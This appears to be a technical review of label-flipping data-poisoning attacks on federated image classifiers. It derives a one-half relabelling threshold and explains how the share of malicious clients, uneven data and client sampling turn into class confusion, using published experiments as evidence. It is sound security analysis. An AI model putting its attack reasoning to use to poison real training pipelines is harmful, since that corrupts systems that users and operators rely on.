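# Label-flipping attacks on federated classifiers: how many corrupted nodes cause a targeted class confusion

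## Federated training, relabelled classes and how the damage is measured

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the many parties who hold it. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the altered copy to a central server, which merges the copies into one. Google uses the method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and WeBank for credit-risk prediction, according to *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), a critical review of attacks on such systems. The research literature calls the parties clients, participants, peers or nodes interchangeably.

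The server cannot check the training records because they never leave the clients. A label-flipping attacker exploits this by controlling some of the clients and relabelling every example of one class in their data as another, so that the shared model starts to confuse the two. The number of clients needed depends partly on how the server merges the clients' copies of the model and partly on how much confusion counts as success, a threshold that varies widely between published studies.

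### One round of training

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs that much of this research uses, has ten classes, including airplane, bird, cat and dog. Every training example pairs an input with a label, which is the class that a person or process assigned to it. For a new input, the classifier computes a probability for each class and predicts the class with the highest one. A photograph that scores 0.48 for airplane and 0.45 for bird is therefore classified as an airplane, as is one that scores 0.99 for airplane. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters, the thousands or millions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that each training input gets a higher probability for its labelled class. If the label is wrong, training raises the probability of the wrong class.

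The standard method for doing this across many clients is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Training runs in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server holds a model with parameters $w_t$. It picks a set of clients $S_t$, usually at random, and sends each of them $w_t$. Every chosen client $k$ trains that model on its own $n_k$ examples, in one or more passes, and returns the resulting parameters $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then takes an average in which a client with more examples counts for more:

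$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k\in S_t}\frac{n_k}{\sum_{j\in S_t} n_j}\;w_{t+1}^{k}$$

The pseudo-code of McMahan and colleagues sums over all clients, which fits the case where all of them train. When the server picks only some, the weights of the chosen clients have to add up to one. Perifanis and Pavlidis write the formula that way in *Federated Art Chase* (2026), a tutorial report with its own poisoning experiments.

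Some experimenters use a plain average instead:

$$w_{t+1}=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{k\in S_t} w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues did so in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020), an early study of label flipping in this setting. They used 50 clients, and the server chose five in each of 200 rounds. The clients held roughly equal amounts of data, so the choice of formula hardly mattered. It matters when sizes differ. If one client in a round of five has 2,000 examples and the other four have 500 each, the large client's update gets half of the total weight under the weighted formula and a fifth under the plain one.

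An aggregation rule is any formula for combining the parameters that clients return. FedAvg accepts all of them. A robust rule limits the influence of unusual updates, where an update is the difference between the parameters a client returns and those it received.

How the data is spread across clients also matters. Client datasets are IID (independent and identically distributed) when each resembles a random sample of the whole, and non-IID when class proportions differ from client to client. McMahan and colleagues built both kinds from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For the IID version, they shuffled 60,000 images and gave 600 to each of 100 clients. For the non-IID version, they sorted the images by digit, cut them into 200 blocks of 300 and gave each client two blocks, so most clients had only two digits. Data on real phones is non-IID because each phone reflects one person's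 habits. With IID data, a tenth of the clients hold about a tenth of the airplane images, but with non-IID data they may hold most of them or none.

### The attack

The attacker picks a source class and a target class, then mislabels examples of the first as the second. Tolpegin and colleagues write airplane → bird for an attack in which every malicious client relabels each airplane in its own data as a bird. The flip runs one way, so birds keep the label bird. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues specify in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (2022) that the client leaves the images unchanged and trains with the same model design, loss function and settings as everyone else before sending in its result.

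Two quantities describe the size of such an attack. The malicious fraction $m$ is the share of clients that the attacker controls. The relabelled share $q$ is the share of source-class training examples, across all clients, that carry the target label. Suppose 50 clients hold 100 airplanes each, and five malicious clients label all of theirs as birds. Then 500 of the 5,000 airplanes carry the label bird, and $m$ and $q$ are both 10%.

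Almost anyone who controls a client can flip labels. The attacker doesn't need to know the model's design or the other clients' data, and the relabelling happens once, before training, and takes very little computation. Jebreel and colleagues give the examples of marking spam as legitimate mail and fraudulent activity as honest.

Label flipping is a form of data poisoning, in which the attacker alters a client's training data and lets the ordinary software compute the update. In model poisoning, the attacker breaks into the client and alters the update itself. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) describes a common view that model poisoning includes data poisoning as a special case, since bad data also changes the update. But data poisoning can't produce every update that model poisoning can. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(*x*,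 *y*). Training computes updates from slopes, and the slope of this function with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, whatever the data. An attacker who writes the update directly can replace that slope with any number, or multiply the whole update by ten. Experiments with directly altered updates are therefore a poor guide to how many label-flipping clients an attacker needs.

"Label flipping" can also mean changing labels at random to make the model worse at everything, as in *Towards Attack-tolerant Federated Learning via Critical Parameter Analysis* (2023). Random errors are spread across all the wrong classes, so the correct label can remain the most common one. With ten classes, a client that replaces 80% of its labels with random wrong ones still labels 20% of its airplanes as airplane and only about 9% as each of the other nine classes. If it instead relabels that 80% of airplanes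 as bird, bird labels outnumber airplane labels four to one. *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* (2026) treats random and targeted changes separately, using random noise to represent low-quality clients and a flip from class 1 to class 0 as the attack.

Another variant relabels every class at once. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe a version for an even number $C$ of classes, numbered from 0, in which label $y$ becomes $C-1-y$, so with ten classes 0 becomes 9 and 1 becomes 8. Every class is then both a source and a target, and the attacker wants low accuracy across all classes. A backdoor attack, by contrast, makes the model give the attacker's label only when an input carries a chosen trigger, such as a small patch of white pixels.

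NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists label flipping both as a crude way to degrade a whole model, which may require a large percentage of poisoned examples, and as a way to change the prediction on a small number of chosen inputs, for which "several poisoned samples" are enough. The class-to-class attack falls between these because it has to change the predictions for an entire class of ordinary inputs without affecting the other classes. Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues call this aim "semi-targeted" in *GShield* (2025), though they too call the attack itself targeted.

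### Recall, attack success rate and accuracy

Source-class recall, which Jebreel and colleagues call source class accuracy, is the share of source-class test inputs that the model classifies correctly. For label flipping, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of source-class test inputs that the model classifies as the target class. For a backdoor, it is the share of triggered inputs that the model classifies as the target class, so the two rates count different images. For example, Perifanis and Pavlidis, who relabel drawings of circles as donuts, measure label flipping on 500 unmodified circles and their backdoor on 4,500 drawings of everything except donuts, with the trigger added. Overall accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model classifies correctly.

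Accuracy is a poor way to detect this attack. Suppose a classifier correctly labels all 1,000 images in a test set, with 100 images from each of ten classes. If an attack makes it misread 50 of the 100 airplanes and no other images, source-class recall falls from 100% to 50%, but accuracy falls only to 95%. The loss of accuracy equals the loss of recall times the class's share of the test set, as long as recall for the other classes doesn't change. With 100 equal classes, the same attack would lower accuracy by half a percentage point. Perifanis and Pavlidis checked this arithmetic on their most extreme run, where losing nearly all of one class in ten lowered accuracy by 9.7 points.

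Lost recall can also include source-class images assigned to a third class rather than the target. For source-class images, recall, ASR and the share going to third classes add up to 100%. The table continues the example, with the other 900 images classified correctly throughout.

| | Airplanes called airplane | Called bird (target) | Called something else | Recall | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
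| No attack | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All errors go to the target | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| Most errors go elsewhere | 50 | 10 | 40 | 50% | 10% | 95% |

An attack meant to get airplanes classified as birds works well in the second row and badly in the third, but recall and accuracy do not distinguish the two rows. If a study reports only recall, readers can infer only that the ASR is at most 100% minus recall. This matters when comparing studies, because Tolpegin and colleagues track recall, Perifanis and Pavlidis track ASR, and Jebreel and colleagues track both.

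The term ASR doesn't always refer to the same thing, either. *Federated Learning Under Attack* (2024), a study of data poisoning in computer networks, reports an ASR that is almost exactly one minus accuracy. At an attack level of 2%, ASR is 0.9457 and accuracy is 0.0537; at 3%, ASR is 0.0329 and accuracy is 0.9680. This ASR appears to be an overall error rate, and it changes sharply between neighbouring attack levels. The paper counts an attack as successful when accuracy and ASR both reach 0.40. Because the two add up to about one, both can reach 0.40 only if each lies between about 0.40 and 0.60, so the test picks out models that are right about half of the time and cannot locate the point at which one class is mistaken for another.

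### What counts as an effect

Classifiers confuse some classes even without an attack. Tolpegin and colleagues found that an unpoisoned model misclassified 16 of the 1,000 airplanes in the CIFAR-10 test set as birds and 200 of the 1,000 dogs as cats. An attack success rate (ASR) of 20% would therefore be a serious result for airplane → bird but would show no effect for dog → cat, where it equals the baseline error rate. Measuring the damage from an attack requires subtracting this baseline from the ASR.

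Results also vary from run to run, because the malicious clients and the clients the server picks each round are chosen at random. Tolpegin and colleagues averaged their main experiments over ten runs. With 10% of clients malicious, the standard deviation of source-class recall reached 1.45 percentage points. In one setting with 2% malicious, average recall was a point higher than without an attack, which is surely noise. The spread can be far larger in other experiments. *AntiFLipper* (2025), which compares defences over three random seeds, gives ±15.8 for the accuracy of one robust aggregation rule on non-IID data.

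A measurable effect is therefore a change from the background confusion that is larger than the variation between repeated runs. As a rough example, if clean and attacked runs both have a standard deviation of 1.45 points, the difference between two ten-run averages has a standard error of about 0.65 points, so a gap of 1.3 points is unlikely to be chance. With a single run of each, the gap has to be about four points.

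A real effect may still be small. When Tolpegin and colleagues call the attack effective at a small percentage of malicious clients, they mean that recall drops visibly, though the model still recognises most examples of the class. Damage can be divided into three levels, illustrated here for a class with a recall of 90% before the attack. A *first detectable effect* is any change that passes the test above, such as a fall to 86%. *Half of the class lost* means that recall falls to half of its clean value, here 45%; where a study reports only the ASR, the nearest equivalent is an ASR of 50%. *Near-total loss* means recall below a tenth of its clean value, or an ASR above 90%. In a ten-class model with equally sized classes, these falls in recall would lower overall accuracy by about 0.4, 4.5 and 8 percentage points.

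## Why relabelled examples turn one class into another

Whether relabelled airplanes change a prediction depends on how many correctly labelled examples of the same kind push the classifier the other way.

### How one example moves the scores

The earlier layers of a neural-network classifier reduce an image to a list of numbers, its features $h$. The output layer holds a list of weights $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$ for each class $c$, and computes a score $z_c=w_c\cdot h+b_c$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

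$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss $L=-\ln p_y$, where $y$ is the label of the example. The loss is close to zero when the model gives the labelled class a probability near one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For the weights of class $c$ it is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_c}=(p_c-\mathbf{1}[y=c])\,h$$

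where $\mathbf{1}[y=c]$ equals 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. A training step moves the weights a short way against the gradient. It therefore raises the score of the labelled class in proportion to $1-p_y$, and lowers every other score in proportion to the probability that class currently has.

Suppose the model assigns a photograph of an airplane a probability of 0.70 for airplane, 0.20 for bird and 0.0125 for each of the eight other classes. The table shows how strongly training on the photograph raises or lowers each score under the two possible labels.

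| | Airplane (source) | Bird (target) | Each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current probability | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.0125 |
| Push if the label is airplane | +0.30 | −0.20 | −0.0125 |
| Push if the label is bird | −0.70 | +0.80 | −0.0125 |

Training on the photograph with its correct label raises the airplane score and lowers the bird score. Relabelling it as a bird reverses both effects and makes them stronger, because the model predicts a different class from the new label. Whatever the current probabilities, the change of label shifts the push on the airplane score by −1 and the push on the bird score by +1. The eight other classes get the same small push under either label, so a poisoned classifier can mistake airplanes for birds and still recognise trucks.

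This cancellation is exact only for one step from the same starting model. Over more steps of local training, the honest and poisoned versions diverge. Jebreel and colleagues had one client train an 11-million-parameter network on CIFAR-10 with correct labels, then again with its cats relabelled as dogs. In the output weights for cat and dog, the two updates pointed 115 degrees apart, and the poisoned one was almost three times as large (64.4 against 23.4). In the weights for the other eight classes, the angle was only 18 degrees, with sizes of 66.0 and 55.3. Across all parameters, the two updates were 0.41 degrees apart.

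The relabelled examples also affect the earlier layers. Training on an airplane labelled as a bird moves its features closer to the bird weights and further from the airplane weights than training with the correct label would. Perifanis and Pavlidis prevent this in their experiments by freezing the earlier layers and training only the output layer, so the formula above describes everything that a malicious client in their system can change.

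### The balance point at one half

The threshold below is a deduction from the gradient and not a measurement. Suppose many source-class examples have the same features $h$, and a share $q$ of them carry the target label. Averaged over these examples, the gradient is $(p_{\text{source}}-(1-q))\,h$ for the source weights, $(p_{\text{target}}-q)\,h$ for the target weights and $p_c\,h$ for any other class. Training stops moving the scores when all of these are zero:

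$$p_{\text{source}}=1-q,\qquad p_{\text{target}}=q,\qquad p_{\text{other}}=0$$

The prediction is therefore "source" as long as $q$ is below one half and "target" once $q$ is above it.

At $q=10\%$, for instance, the model settles at a source probability of 0.9, so it still predicts the source class. At that point, each correctly labelled example pushes the source score up by 0.1, and each relabelled one pushes it down by 0.9. The pushes cancel because there are nine correctly labelled examples for every relabelled one.

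What the attack has used up is the margin, the gap between the source and target scores:

$$z_{\text{source}}-z_{\text{target}}=\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$$

The margin is 4.60 when 1% of the source labels are wrong, 2.20 at 10%, 0.85 at 30%, 0.41 at 40% and 0 at 50%. More than half of the drop occurs between 1% and 10%, with no change in recall on clear images. At 40% the model still classifies every clear source image correctly, but any disturbance that moves the two scores 0.41 closer together makes them equal.

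Research on accidental mislabelling finds the same threshold. Errors are class-dependent when they depend on an example's true class but not on what the example looks like, as when a client relabels all of its airplanes. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) shows that the tipping point depends on how many wrong classes share the errors. If errors spread evenly over $k$ wrong classes, the correct label stays the most common until the error rate passes $k/(k+1)$, which is 90% for nine wrong classes and 50% for one.

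They tested this on artificial data with up to ten classes of points in a plane and 100 training points per class. They trained a small network five times per setting. When all the mislabelled points in a class were given the same wrong label, accuracy broke down at an error rate of 50%. Their experiment mislabelled points in every class at once, whereas a label-flipping attacker mislabels only one class, but the arithmetic is the same for an example that clearly belongs to the source class.

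Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version in *Label Noise*. If every input clearly belongs to one class, the best possible classifier is unchanged exactly when the true label remains the single most common label for every kind of input. If some inputs are ambiguous, the only errors that are harmless for every possible dataset are those that occur at the same rate in every class and spread evenly over the wrong classes. One-way flipping does not meet these conditions, so ambiguous inputs need a separate calculation.

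### Ambiguous inputs change first

Some images would divide even an honest dataset. Among training images that look like a certain blurred silhouette, perhaps 70% are airplanes and 30% are birds. Let $s$ and $t$ be the probabilities that honest data give to the source and the target for such an input. If the attacker relabels a share $q$ of the source examples, the fitted probabilities become $(1-q)s$ for the source and $t+qs$ for the target. Oyen and colleagues write the effect of a flip on a single input in this form. Rearranging the inequality $t+qs>(1-q)s$ gives the share at which the target overtakes the source:

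$$q>\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{t}{s}\right)$$

The threshold is about 17% for honest probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, 29% for 0.7 and 0.3, and 44% for 0.9 and 0.1. A perfectly clear input has $t=0$, so its threshold is 50%.

When an input can belong only to the source or target class, $t=1-s$, and the same condition means that the input keeps the source label only if $s$ is greater than $1/(2(1-q))$. This agrees with the two-class formula that *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (Zhu, Zhang and Ren, 2026) uses to correct noisy medical data. That formula has a separate error rate for each class, and a one-way attack sets one of them to zero.

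As $q$ grows, an airplane image needs a higher honest airplane probability to be classified correctly, so the confusion spreads from doubtful images to obvious ones. The table applies the condition to an invented test set of 1,000 airplanes that can be confused only with birds. Of these, 40 have an honest airplane probability of 0.52, 60 have 0.65, 50 have 0.80, 50 have 0.88, and the remaining 800 have 0.99.

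| Relabelled share $q$ | Honest source probability needed | Airplanes still classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 960 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 900 |
| 40% | 0.83 | 850 |
| 45% | 0.91 | 800 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0 |

Recall falls slowly at first and then collapses. The drop is detectable at a corrupted share of 10%, but recall falls by half and then to nearly zero within a narrow range just below 50%. The early decline is steeper when more images lie near the border between the two classes. An unpoisoned model confuses dogs with cats more often than airplanes with birds, which suggests that more images lie near the dog-cat border. The calculation therefore predicts that dog → cat will lose recall at a smaller corrupted share than airplane → bird.

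The attack can also send images to a class that the attacker did not choose. For example, an image might have honest probabilities of 0.50 for airplane, 0.45 for ship and 0.05 for bird. Relabelling airplanes as birds lowers the airplane probability but leaves the ship probability at 0.45. The prediction changes to ship once $q$ passes 10%, and to bird only once $q$ passes 80%. Source-class recall falls in such cases without a rise in ASR.

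### Where the calculation can fail

The derivation treats federated averaging as training one model on the pooled data of all clients. This is exact if every client takes part and makes a single step on all of its data, because the weighted average of those steps equals one step on the pool. But clients normally make many steps, and each local model moves towards its own client's labels before the server averages. The shared model can then settle at probabilities other than $1-q$ and $q$. The calculation also takes $q$ as given, but in practice it depends on how many source examples the malicious clients hold.

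A targeted confusion requires a model flexible enough to tell the relevant inputs apart. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, tested this on a version of CIFAR-10 with only two labels, animal and object, after labelling 30% of the cats as objects. A large image network then classified roughly 30% of test cats as objects and left the other animals largely unaffected. A simpler fully connected network did not reproduce the pattern, because it cannot separate cats from dogs well even with correct labels. In a weak model, flipping the labels of one class can also cause errors in classes that resemble it.

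With limited data, one class can turn into another at a smaller relabelled share, because relabelled examples can form a local majority by chance even when they are a minority of the class. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues define a ratio, relative signal strength, for how much certainty about the right answer remains after mislabelling. For a clear source image, it is $1-2q$, where $q$ is the relabelled share, so it is 0.8 at $q=10\%$ and 0.2 at $q=40\%$. In their error bounds, the part due to limited data is inversely proportional to both this ratio and the square root of the number of examples, so keeping that part constant at $q=40\%$ would take about 25 times as many examples as with clean labels.

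Relabelled examples can also form a local majority because the malicious clients hold an unusual selection of images. Suppose $q$ is 15% overall, but all the relabelled airplanes are seaplanes, which make up a fifth of the class. Then 75% of the seaplanes carry the wrong label, and the model learns to classify seaplanes as birds even though $q$ is far below one half. Oyen and colleagues found the same kind of weakness in artificial data, where accuracy fell significantly at error rates of just 10% and 20% when they concentrated the errors on examples far from any class boundary.

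#### Memorised labels

The failure is more serious when the network memorises individual training examples. Large networks can reproduce every label they train on, including the wrong ones, and their rate of confusion then follows $q$. Nakkiran and Bansal relabelled a varying share of one CIFAR-10 class as another and trained a large network until it made no errors on its training labels. The best possible classifier would have switched abruptly at one half, but the network's error rate on test images stayed close to the relabelled share throughout. Mislabelling 30% of dogs as cats therefore makes such a network classify roughly 30% of new dogs as cats.

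This can happen with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new image the label of the most similar training image. If 30% of the training images of dogs are labelled "cat", about 30% of new dog images will have a mislabelled nearest neighbour. If the classifier instead took a vote among many neighbours, the mislabelled ones would rarely be a majority, and its predictions would follow the one-half rule.

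Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019) reach the same conclusion from theory in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*. They argue that a network with enough capacity predicts class $j$ for true members of class $i$ exactly as often as they carry that label in the training data. Their analysis also implies that evaluating on client data can understate recall. If the test labels are corrupted at the same rate $q$, predictions and labels agree on a share $(1-q)^2+q^2$ of source examples. At $q=40\%$ that is 52%, although true recall is 60%.

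Memorisation makes small attacks more visible and total success harder. When a tenth of the source class is relabelled, a memorising network misclassifies about a tenth of the class, while a network that follows the one-half rule misclassifies only the ambiguous cases. To reach an ASR above 90%, the attacker has to relabel over 90% of the class if the network memorises, but little more than half if it follows the one-half rule. When half the class is relabelled, both networks misclassify about half of it.

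Nakkiran and Bansal found that two common training choices, stopping early and penalising large weights, each keep a model from memorising wrong labels. They also found that a vote among separately trained networks comes much closer to the ideal classifier than the individual networks do. Federated averaging combines parameters rather than votes, so the voting result may not hold for it.

Training only a small output layer also helps against wrong labels. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to features from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, using a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators had mislabelled 40% of the images. It still classified 95.7% of test images correctly. When they flipped labels at random, a network trained end to end got steadily worse as they flipped more labels. Perifanis and Pavlidis also train only the output layer and report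 that label flipping becomes effective only when the attacker relabels most of the source class.

#### Unfinished training

The balance point describes a model whose scores have stopped changing. Chen and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that networks tend to learn broad patterns first and memorise exceptions later. A model may therefore follow the one-half rule if training stops early, but drift towards proportional confusion if training continues.

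In federated training, the server usually picks only some clients in each round, so the share of relabelled examples changes with the selection. Suppose the model gives clear airplanes a source probability of 0.9. In a round with many malicious clients, each relabelled airplane initially pushes the source score down by 0.9, while each correctly labelled one pushes it up by only 0.1, so a single round can do a lot of damage. Later rounds with honest clients repair the damage, and they do so fastest when it is worst, because a correctly labelled airplane pushes the score up most when the model gets it wrong. Recall measured at the end of training therefore depends partly on which clients the server picked in the last few rounds.

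### Label flips compared with arbitrary gradients

The output-layer formula also shows that label flipping limits an attacker more than altering the update directly does. In logistic regression, a two-class model with only an output layer, an example with features $x$ contributes $(p-y)\,x$ to the gradient, where $y$ is 0 or 1. Changing the label therefore adds or subtracts $x$. An attacker who can change only labels can add or subtract the feature vectors of the available images, but can't scale them.

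In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) asked how much harm an attacker can do within that limit. They trained logistic regression on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with two classes and with all ten, for 200 passes over the data, and averaged six runs. Their attacker knows far more than an ordinary label flipper. It sees the current model and the honest gradient before every pass, receives a fresh random share of the data with clean labels, and flips the labels that turn the average gradient furthest from its honest direction. They prove that this choice is the attacker's best at each step, though not over a whole training run.

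In the two-class experiments, flipping 0.1% of all labels per pass lowered accuracy by around 6%, and flipping up to 25% reduced it to the level of guessing. With ten classes, flipping 5% lowered accuracy by 10 to 19%. These figures cover only label flips. The paper compares label flips with arbitrary gradients through a geometric argument about which gradients each attacker can produce, and does not run the two attacks side by side.

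The fall to guessing at 25% does not contradict the one-half rule, because the attack breaks the rule's assumptions. The attacker flips labels in both directions and, on every pass, reselects the examples with the most influence on the model. This concentrates the wrong labels where they affect the model most, much like the relabelled seaplanes. A client that mislabels all of its airplanes once, before training, has none of these advantages, so the 0.1% and 25% figures should not be read as thresholds for the class-to-class attack.

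El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi use "targeted" for an attack that steers the model towards a chosen set of parameters. In the two-class case, these were the parameters of a model trained with the two labels swapped. The untargeted attack opposes the honest gradient. The two attacks did about equally well when the attacker had access to less than roughly 20% of the data. Above that, the untargeted attack did more damage, with a difference in accuracy of up to about 20 percentage points. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi treat this difference as minor, which is hard to accept for a gap that large.

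For a fixed number of flips, the attacker gained more from access to more data than from permission to flip a larger share of the data it already had, because a wider choice of images gives it more directions in which to change the gradient. The experiments cover only logistic regression, but the argument also applies to any network that ends in a softmax layer, as long as the earlier layers stay fixed, because such a network behaves like logistic regression on its own features. The paper does not establish whether choosing labels this carefully helps the attacker over the full training of a deep network.

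## How the number of corrupted clients becomes a share of relabelled training data

The one-half rule applies to the share of source-class examples that are relabelled, not to the share of clients that are corrupted. The two shares are equal when every client holds the same number of source-class examples, the server uses all clients in every round, and each client takes a single training step before the server averages. Federations of phones meet none of these conditions.

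### From clients to examples

Let $s_k$ be the number of source-class examples that client $k$ holds, and let $M$ be the set of malicious clients. If each malicious client relabels all of its source-class examples, the relabelled share is

$$q=\frac{\sum_{k\in M}s_k}{\sum_{k}s_k}$$

A malicious client that relabels only half of its source-class examples adds only half of its $s_k$ to the numerator.

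When clients hold equal amounts of IID data, $q$ equals the malicious fraction $m$, apart from random variation. In the setup used by Tolpegin and colleagues, five randomly chosen clients out of 50 hold about 500 of the 5,000 airplane images, with a standard deviation of about 20, so $q$ is almost always within a percentage point of 10%.

With non-IID data, the share of clients that are corrupted can differ greatly from the share of training data that is relabelled. The table shows an invented federation of ten clients that together hold 11,000 examples, 1,000 of them in the source class.

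| Client | All examples | Source-class examples | Source class as a share of the client's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 400 | 10% |
| 2 | 3,000 | 300 | 10% |
| 3 | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| 4 | 500 | 60 | 12% |
| 5 | 500 | 40 | 8% |
| 6 to 10 | 500 each | 20 each | 4% each |

An attacker who controls clients 1 and 2 has an $m$ of 20% and a $q$ of 70%. An attacker who controls clients 6 to 10 has an $m$ of 50% but a $q$ of only 10%. The same reversal occurs in real partitions. In the sketch-recognition experiment of Perifanis and Pavlidis, three malicious clients out of ten held 64.3% of the source class, while a different set of five held 21.4%.

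Differences in client size alone can make $q$ differ from $m$. In *Towards Understanding Quality Challenges of the Federated Learning for Neural Networks*, Eslami Abyane, Zhu and colleagues (2022) trained a model on brain scans from six medical centres, each holding between 4.3% and 35.9% of the data. If every centre had the same proportion of Alzheimer's patients, an attacker who controlled one centre ($m$ = 17%) would reach a $q$ between 4.3% and 35.9%, depending on the centre.

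How the attacker gets its clients therefore matters. If it gets them at random, each source-class example has a chance $m$ of sitting on a malicious client, so $q$ equals $m$ on average however the data is spread, though uneven data makes $q$ less predictable. In the non-IID split of MNIST by McMahan and colleagues, with two blocks of images per client, any one digit fills about 20 of the 200 blocks. Ten random clients hold two of those 20 blocks on average. In about 11% of draws they hold none, and the attack does nothing. In about 12% they hold four or more, so $q$ is at least 20%. An attacker who knows which clients have the digit can do much better, since ten clients with one block each hold half of its images.

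A single client among many usually has little effect, and El Mestari, Zuziak and Lenzini (2025), in *Poison to Detect*, use this to test whether the server is honest. A client relabels part of its own rarest class, trains on the altered data and sends its model to the server. If the server averages that model with everyone else's, the other clients' data should correct the wrong labels, and the returned model should do badly on the relabelled examples. If the returned model still predicts the wrong labels, the server has probably built it from this client's update alone. This test and two related ones caught a cheating server within one or two rounds, but with F1 scores of at most 0.7, where 1 means no misses or false alarms.

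#### Equal weights for unequal clients

Like the weighted form of federated averaging, the formula for $q$ counts every example equally. Under a plain average, an example on a client with 4,000 examples counts for an eighth as much as one on a client with 500, and the effective relabelled share depends on class proportions:

$$q_{\text{equal}}=\frac{\sum_{k\in M}s_k/n_k}{\sum_k s_k/n_k}$$

Here $n_k$ is the client's total number of examples. In the ten-client federation, the proportions add up to 80 percentage points. Clients 1 and 2 together contribute 20 points, as do clients 6 to 10 together, so both attackers have an effective share of 25%. Equal weighting removes most of the large clients' advantage and gives small clients more influence than their data justifies. It also gives an attacker a reason to split its data among many small clients.

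### Which clients the server picks

With 50 clients, $b$ of them malicious, and five picked at random for each round, the probability that a round contains exactly $j$ malicious clients is

$$P(j)=\binom{b}{j}\binom{50-b}{5-j}\Big/\binom{50}{5}$$

The table gives the results for 5 and 20 malicious clients. The second column assumes equal IID clients.

| Malicious clients among the five | Relabelled share in that round | Share of rounds, 5 of 50 malicious | Share of rounds, 20 of 50 malicious |
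|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 57.7% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 20% | 35.2% | 25.9% |
| 2 | 40% | 6.7% | 36.4% |
| 3 | 60% | 0.5% | 23.4% |
| 4 | 80% | 0.01% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 100% | under 0.001% | 0.7% |

The relabelled share still averages 10% or 40% over all rounds, but when the pool has five malicious clients, no single round has a share of 10%. Over 200 such rounds, about 115 are expected to include no malicious clients, and about one is expected to have a majority of them.

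With 20 malicious clients, most of the source-class examples in use carry the wrong label in about 62 of the 200 rounds (31%). The model from such a round may fail on the whole class, even though the overall $q$ of 40% would leave clear source images correctly classified if the server trained on the pooled data.

The number of clients sampled matters as well as the proportion that are malicious. If the server samples 10 clients from a pool of 100 that includes 10 malicious ones, $m$ and the sampled fraction are the same as before, but the chance of a malicious majority falls from 0.5% to about 0.003%.

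Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, prove how large a sample is enough to keep malicious clients in check for a whole training run. Suppose that $b$ of $n$ clients are malicious and that the server picks $\hat n$ of them in each of $T$ rounds. The sample contains no more than $\hat b$ malicious clients in any round, with probability at least $p$, if

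$$\hat n\ge\frac{\ln\big(T/(1-p)\big)}{D(\hat b/\hat n,\;b/n)},\qquad D(\alpha,\beta)=\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{\beta}+(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta}$$

where $D$ grows with the gap between the share the server can tolerate and the true share. For 200 rounds without a single malicious majority, at 99% probability, the condition asks for about 23 clients per round when 10% of a large population is malicious. At 40% it asks for about 500. Allouah and colleagues use the condition for servers with robust aggregation rules, but it concerns only the draw, so it applies to plain averaging too. They also point out that most earlier theory on malicious clients assumed that every client takes part in every round, which hides the problem.

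Full participation is realistic when the clients are a few organisations. In the study by Eslami Abyane and colleagues, all six medical centres trained in every round, whereas only ten of the 100 simulated phones took part in each round. With full participation, the relabelled share is the same in each round, and the final model doesn't depend on which clients are drawn for the last one. An attacker also gains nothing by being available more often than other clients. The number of malicious clients then matters only through $q$ and the local training described below.

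### Early, late and last rounds

A label-flipping client affects the model only in the rounds it joins, so the damage depends on how long the model retains the effect. Tolpegin and colleagues ran the standard experiments on this in 2020, using CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing). They divided the 200 rounds into early and late at round 75, when accuracy had begun to level off.

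In one set of runs, the malicious clients were active only before round 75. Source-class recall fell visibly during that period and recovered soon after. By the end it was about the same as in runs without an attack, though a few CIFAR-10 runs needed another 50 to 100 rounds to catch up. In the other set, the malicious clients were active only from round 75. Recall then swung widely from one round to the next, dropping when the server happened to pick several malicious clients and returning to its usual level when the server picked fewer. One of these CIFAR-10 runs finished about 10% below the unpoisoned model.

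When the number of malicious clients changed by three or four between consecutive rounds, recall rose or fell by as much as 40 to 60%. We would expect this if the relabelled share of the current round matters more than the share over all of training.

The last round therefore strongly affects the result. Tolpegin and colleagues compared runs in which the server picked at least one malicious client in round 200 with runs in which it picked none.

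| Flip | Recall with a malicious client in the last round | Recall without one | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane → bird | 73.90% | 82.45% | 8.55 |
| Automobile → truck | 77.30% | 89.40% | 12.10 |
| Dog → cat | 57.50% | 73.10% | 15.60 |
| Trouser → dress | 84.32% | 96.25% | 11.93 |
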